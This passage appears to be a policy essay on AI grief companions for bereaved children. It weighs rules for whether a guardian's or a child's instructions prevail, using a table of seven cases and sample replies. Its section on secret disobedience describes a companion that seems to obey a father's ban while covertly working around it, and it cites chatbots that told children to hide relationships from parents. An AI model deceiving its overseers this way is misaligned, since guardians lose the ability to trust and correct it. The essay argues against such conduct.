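Nadia's mother may have said before she died that she never wanted anyone to imitate her. Even if Nadia and her father both want to go ahead, they should respect this, because a griefbot would attribute words to her that she can't correct. Nadia could still talk about her mother, since the stories are Nadia's too. If nobody knows what her mother wanted, the family shouldn't treat her silence as permission. Chinese draft rules from April 2026, reported by GDN Online, would ban using other people's personal information to create digital humans without their consent, but a company can't ask for consent after the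 person has died.

The hardest case is when everyone agrees, as Anna and John did. A mother who spends her last weeks building a griefbot for her child has made her wishes about as clear as anyone can. But she can approve only the answers she sees, not what the griefbot will say three years later when her child asks whether the death was his fault. She presumably wanted to comfort him, and she could do much of that by recording a favourite story or a message for each birthday. His father could keep the rest of the material unaltered until their son is 18 and can decide whether he wants a griefbot.

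When Nadia asks for her mother's voice tonight, the companion could say that it can't be her mum and would only be making things up. It could then ask what she wants to tell her mother, or what she thinks her mother would say. As in the empty chair exercise, the answer would come from Nadia's own memories. The companion isn't a therapist, so if she becomes very upset, it should stop and encourage her to go to her father. He may have an old voicemail from her mother, even an ordinary one, that they could listen to together.

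## Rules for deciding whose instruction prevails, tested on the same cases

If anyone in a family objects to a griefbot, the companion can decline to provide one. The rest of Nadia's conflict is harder to resolve because her father won't allow the nightly talks she insists on continuing, so the companion needs a rule for deciding whose instruction to follow.

### Four rules

All four rules below assume that the company obeys the law and knows who gave each instruction.

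- Guardian rule: the companion follows every instruction from a guardian, even if the child objects.
- Child rule: the companion does what the child wants, unless this would put her or someone else in serious danger.
- Judgement rule: the companion considers what the child and the guardian want, then does whatever it judges best for the child.
- Divided rule: the guardian decides whether the child has access, which product she uses and for how long. The child has a say over what they discuss and at what pace, and her say grows with her understanding. Neither of them can order the companion to deceive the child about a death or to conceal danger.

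The divided rule needs more detail before anyone could apply it to Nadia. For a five-year-old, the guardian would choose the subjects. For a ten-year-old, he could stop the companion from raising a subject and limit it to short replies, but he couldn't make it ignore her when she raised the subject herself. A sixteen-year-old would choose her own subjects.

Only the guardian rule closely resembles a published proposal. The other three were devised for comparison, though the divided rule borrows from existing ideas.

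### The case for each rule

The America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* comes closest to the guardian rule. The institute, a conservative US think tank, wants lawmakers to make AI companies link each child's account to a guardian's, giving parents "the final say" on how the child uses the product. For example, a parent could type into a text box that conversations should stay suitable for a PG-13 film. The guardian rule goes further than the proposal, which doesn't mention parents ordering a companion to lie.

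The institute's best evidence is the lawsuit over J.F., a teenager whose chatbot allegedly suggested that killing his parents would be justified. When his mother forgot to buy a sharpener for his drawing supplies, the chatbot asked whether his parents were trying to kill his hobbies. His parents had banned social media at home and blocked apps rated above 12+, but Apple's App Store rated Character.AI 12+, and J.F. downloaded it at 15 without telling them. When he stopped talking and lost twenty pounds, they searched his phone, cut his screen time and asked his therapist for help, but it still took them months to find the chatbot.

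J.F.'s parents were attentive, but they didn't know about the product that was turning their son against them. Their case strongly supports telling guardians which products a child uses and letting them cut off access. It supports letting guardians dictate every answer less strongly, because J.F.'s parents never had the chance to use even the simplest control.

The guardian rule is also predictable. Nadia's father would know what his instruction would do, and nobody at the company would have to guess his motives. Many parents would welcome that. *PACEE* (2025), which studied AI support for parents teaching young children about emotions, found that parents saw themselves as the primary decision-makers in their children's education and were wary of AI overstepping family boundaries.

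The child rule favors Nadia because she uses the companion and would be the one to lose it. She knows which stories comfort her, while her father may want to ban them because they hurt him. She had no say in her mother's death or in most of what followed, and a companion that respected her wishes would leave her in control of something. She could also confide in it without wondering whose wishes it would follow. But no published proposal appears to go this far. Even the English law on competent children requires a doctor to try to involve the parents before giving a girl contraception.

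Both of these rules can require something plainly bad for a child, because they depend mainly on who gave the instruction. Nadia's father might ban talk of her mother because it gives Nadia nightmares, or because he can't stand overhearing it. A sensible aunt would respond differently to each reason, and the judgement rule would let a companion do the same. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Code That Binds Us* that systems built to satisfy people's immediate wishes may neglect what those people would want on reflection. They leave open whether an AI assistant should serve a user's longer-term interests instead, which could mean challenging the user. Under the judgement rule, a companion should serve Nadia's longer-term interests, even if that means challenging her or her father.

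The divided rule is meant to give each decision to the person best placed to make it. Nadia's father can see whether she is tired at breakfast, so he sets the hours. She knows what she wants to tell the companion about her mother, so she has a say in that. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), parents and experts saw more risk when an AI started, escalated or dominated a conversation than when it followed what the young person intended. This is a good reason to let Nadia, rather than the companion, set the pace, but it doesn't show that she should set it against her father's wishes.

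In medicine, doctors, patients and carers already share decisions, each contributing what they know. Yang and colleagues drew on that model when they divided responsibility for the Moxie robot's shutdown, but they didn't specify whose instruction a robot should follow. The divided rule's fixed limits on guardians resemble a principle in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which lets an operator restrict what Claude does for a user but not use Claude as a tool against that user's basic interests.

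### The seven cases

The table applies each rule literally. Nadia already knows that her mother is dead, so the third case is about a different family, with a five-year-old who doesn't know yet.

| Case | Guardian rule | Child rule | Judgement rule | Divided rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nadia's father bans any mention of her mother | Never mentions her, even if Nadia does | Carries on with the stories | Depends on why it thinks he is asking | Doesn't raise the subject, replies briefly if Nadia does |
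| He orders immediate deletion | Erases everything at once | Refuses while Nadia wants to continue | Stays if it thinks the talks help her | Stops the talks at once, warns him what he would erase, then erases it if he confirms |
| A father tells it to say that a dead mother is travelling | Lies | May tell a five-year-old that her mother is dead | Lies if it thinks the truth would do more harm | Refuses to lie, sends the child to her father |
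| A sixteen-year-old wants privacy from her father | Shows him whatever he asks for | Private unless there is danger | Decides each time | Private unless there is danger |
| Two guardians disagree about ending the talks | Gives no answer | Follows the child | Picks a side | Uses the stricter setting for now, erases nothing |
| A foster child has no linked guardian | Has nobody to obey | Follows the child | Decides everything | Cautious time limits, usual say over subjects |
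| A child says her guardian hurts her | Tells him if he asks | Follows her wishes about whom to tell, unless she is in serious danger | Acts on its own view of whether it is true | Keeps it from him, helps her reach another adult |

#### Where the guardian rule fails

The guardian rule fails worst in the last row, where the child has told the companion that her father hurts her. If he asks what she said, the companion must tell him. The rule also makes the companion lie to the five-year-old for as long as her father wants.

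Most defenders of parental authority would surely make exceptions for both cases. Those exceptions are sensible, but they give the guardian rule fixed limits. It then differs from the divided rule mainly on Nadia's stories and the sixteen-year-old's privacy.

#### Where the child rule fails

Suppose the five-year-old asks where Mummy is and wants a true answer. If the companion did as she wished, she would learn from an app that her mother was dead, perhaps while alone.

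The child rule also handles slow harm badly. Nadia might stay up late with the companion, stop telling her father anything and still be in no serious danger, so the companion would stay against his wishes. He could take away her tablet, but a father shouldn't need a workaround to remove a product from his home. The rule would also reward the company for making Nadia want the companion, because her father couldn't cancel it while she wanted to keep it. Counting lost sleep as "danger" would solve this, but the companion would then have to judge how much sleep a child can safely lose, which is close to the judgement rule.

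#### The sixteen-year-old's privacy

The judgement rule is the worst for a sixteen-year-old who wants privacy. If the companion decides each time what to pass on, she can't know beforehand what is private, and she may stop writing honestly even if the companion never tells her father anything.

This case also shows that the divided rule doesn't cover who may read the conversations. Privacy isn't a matter of access, time or product, and doesn't quite fit under subject or pace. It seems best to treat it as part of the child's growing say, because a girl who expects her father to read every line can't freely choose what to discuss. Her father might reply that he can't make good decisions about access without reading the conversations. That is reasonable when the child is ten, and a short summary is a compromise at that age. His argument is weaker when she is sixteen, although Neugnot-Cerioli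 notes that adolescents' drive for autonomy develops faster than their critical judgement, which is one reason to keep alerts about danger.

#### Two guardians, or none

No rule deals well with two guardians who disagree. Under the guardian rule, whoever gave the last instruction would probably win. The child rule produces an answer, but it gives each parent a reason to pressure Nadia, which would be miserable for her. Under the judgement rule, software would settle a dispute between two adults after hearing mainly from a child.

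The divided rule pauses the talks. This also favors one parent, since the one who wants the talks to stop gets their way until the argument ends, but it leaves both outcomes open. The company should tell both parents what it has done and let them or a court settle the disagreement.

A company following the guardian rule would have to turn away a foster child with no linked guardian or let her use the companion with no adult in charge. The divided rule needs someone to make the guardian's decisions, so the operator's default limits would apply until the agency responsible for her names a person. Those limits would be the same whether she has moved house three times this year or lived with the same carer since she was two. She would at least keep her say over what she discusses.

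### What is wrong with letting the companion judge

The judgement rule would give a company's product power over a family. Manzini and colleagues point out that AI developers can make decisions that affect users' interests while facing little risk of comparable consequences themselves. If the companion wrongly kept talking to Nadia against her father's orders, she and her father would suffer the consequences, while the company might lose a subscription.

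The companion would also have little evidence to judge by. Neugnot-Cerioli writes that research on how human-like AI affects adolescents still lags behind the products. A company may replace the model before anyone knows whether its judgements were good.

A model's mistakes would also affect more children than a parent's. If Nadia's father wrongly believes that children get over a death faster when nobody mentions it, he affects one child. A model that wrongly treats nightly talks about a dead parent as always healthy affects every bereaved child who uses it, and their parents have no way to compare their children's experiences.

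OpenAI has rejected a similar idea. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from its rulebook, the company warns that a model risks paternalism if it "privately decides" what its user really wants. The objection seems stronger when the model would also be overruling a parent.

Better judgement wouldn't give the companion authority over Nadia's father, just as it wouldn't give her aunt authority over him. Supporters of the judgement rule could reply that models are improving quickly and may soon judge better than an exhausted father on most nights. They may be right, and if so, he would have a reason to listen to the companion. If Nadia is happy for him to know, it could tell him that she seems calmer after telling a story, and leave the decision to him.

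They could also reply, correctly, that every rule needs some judgement. Under the divided rule, software still has to decide whether "I want to be with Mum" is a sign of danger, and ChatGPT's alerts were unreliable when the Youth AI Safety Institute tested them, so the rule may miss some dangers. But the judgement rule requires software to make such judgements every night, about everything, while the divided rule requires them only where the alternative is to ignore a possible emergency, and there they usually lead to a person getting involved.

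### Who draws the lines

The divided rule is less tidy than it looks. It allows Nadia's father to limit her to two minutes a night, which is a decision about time but leaves no room for the drive to the sea. It also allows him to switch her to a product that only teaches maths. If the companion tried to work out whether he had chosen two minutes to protect her sleep or to silence her, it would be judging him again.

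A better objection is that if he may remove the companion altogether, he should also be allowed to keep it and ban one subject, since someone with the larger power usually has the smaller one too. But the ban could do Nadia more harm than the removal. She would lose a listener if the companion went, but she may find another. A companion that chats about football and ignores every mention of her mother could teach her that people don't talk about her mother.

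But a father who can't get the silence he wants may delete the companion, and Nadia would then lose it because of a limit meant to protect her. This is the main reason for the compromise of short replies. Some fathers will still delete the companion, but the compromise gives a father most of what he asked for and gives Nadia an answer when she says she misses her mother.

Someone also has to decide how much say a ten-year-old should have. If the company decides alone, it will be tempted to choose whatever rules keep children talking most. Legislators could set the fixed limits, since a ban on lying to a child about her mother's death hardly needs adjusting for each family. The other rules are harder to write into law. Companies could consult parents, children and people who work with bereaved families, then publish the ages at which children get more say, and an outside body could check that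 companies follow these rules. Age is a crude measure of understanding, so a guardian should be able to give a mature child more say before the published age.

People will disagree about the result. In Yang and colleagues' survey about Moxie, Democrats tended to blame the company and want legislation, while Republicans stressed parents' responsibility and preferred market solutions. The survey was small, but a company that told Republican parents they couldn't ban a subject would probably hear similar arguments.

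### Refusing openly and disobeying in secret

Under the divided rule, the companion sometimes has to refuse an instruction from Nadia's father. It matters a great deal whether the companion refuses openly, by telling him it won't do what he asked, or disobeys secretly, by letting him believe it has complied and then doing something else.

A companion can disobey secretly without telling a direct lie. Suppose Nadia's guardian bans all talk of her mother and the companion accepts, then asks Nadia to write a story about a woman who gets lost on the way to the sea. It has technically kept to the ban but deceived him. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's new rulebook prohibits its models from getting around restrictions through indirect action. Anthropic wants Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector". Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but it must make clear that it isn't helping.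 It shouldn't do a worse job on purpose while implying that this is its best.

Under the divided rule, Nadia's father doesn't receive transcripts, so he has to rely on what the companion tells him about what it does at nine o'clock. If it deceived him once, even for a good reason, he couldn't tell which of its other assurances were true, and it would be sensible for him to delete it.

He would also have good reason to be suspicious. The America First Policy Institute cites 50 hours of tests on child accounts by the HEAT Initiative, in which Character.AI's chatbots routinely told supposed children to keep their relationships secret from their parents. A companion that secretly disobeyed him out of kindness would look no different to him from those chatbots. Nadia would also be involved in the deception, because she would know that the companion was breaking his rule and would have to hide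 it from him.

If the companion openly refuses his instruction, Nadia's father is still in charge. He knows that it won't ignore Nadia when she mentions her mother, and he can accept that, complain to the company or end her access. He should learn of the refusal when he types the instruction into his settings, so that he doesn't find out weeks later from Nadia.

The difficult exception is the child whose guardian hurts her. If the companion tells him, "I won't show you what she said about you," it has refused openly and put her in danger. It can avoid this without lying if the company tells all guardians at the start that it withholds some records to protect children and doesn't announce when it does so. An abusive guardian then can't infer anything from the companion's silence about a particular night. A few innocent fathers will wonder what their children have said, but that seems acceptable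 because the alternative is to warn the abusive ones.

The companion should be just as open with Nadia. If it obeys her father's ban by changing the subject whenever she mentions her mother, she may think it has forgotten the stories or that she has said something wrong. It should tell her what it can't discuss and suggest someone she can talk to instead, because a ten-year-old may not know where else to turn.

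### What the companion might say

The replies below follow the divided rule and assume that Nadia's father is using a verified guardian account. When he bans any mention of her mother, the companion could tell him:

"I'll stop bringing up Nadia's mother. If Nadia mentions her, I'll still give a short, kind answer and suggest that she talk to you or someone else she trusts. Nadia will need to know about this change, and it would be better coming from you. Would you like to tell her before tonight?"

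This reply doesn't tell him that he is wrong, since the companion has no idea whether he is. If he does tell Nadia, the companion needn't explain the ban again unless she asks. If he doesn't, it could say to her that evening:

"Your dad has asked me not to bring up your mum, so I won't start talking about her. You haven't done anything wrong, and it's fine to miss her. If you want to talk about her, I can help you think of someone to ask."

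Nadia may start telling the story of the sea anyway. The companion could answer, "Two hours in the wrong direction is a long way! Is there someone in your family who'd like to hear about that day?" It shouldn't ask what happened next, because that would draw out the conversation her father wanted to limit. If she says nobody will listen, it should help her find someone who will, perhaps her aunt or a teacher.

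When he orders immediate deletion, the companion could say:

"Nadia can't start new conversations now. I haven't erased anything yet. Deleting the account will also permanently delete the stories she told about her mother. You can save them with her first, or confirm that you want to delete everything now."

It should give this warning once. Asking him three times whether he was sure, or telling him how sad Nadia would be, would be the same kind of pressure that companion apps use on departing users. If Nadia opens the app before he has told her, the screen could show this message: "Your dad has ended these conversations. You didn't do anything wrong. This was a computer program, so it won't be lonely. Please go and talk to him about it." The app shouldn't promise that her stories are safe unless someone has saved them.

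To the father who wants his five-year-old to believe that her mother is travelling, the companion could say:

"I can't tell her that, because it isn't true. I also won't tell her that her mother has died, because she should hear that from you. If she asks where her mother is, I'll say that's a question for you. I can help you find simple words for it now, or you could ask someone to be with you when you tell her."

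If she asks before he has told her, the companion need only say, "That's a question for Daddy. Can you go and find him?"
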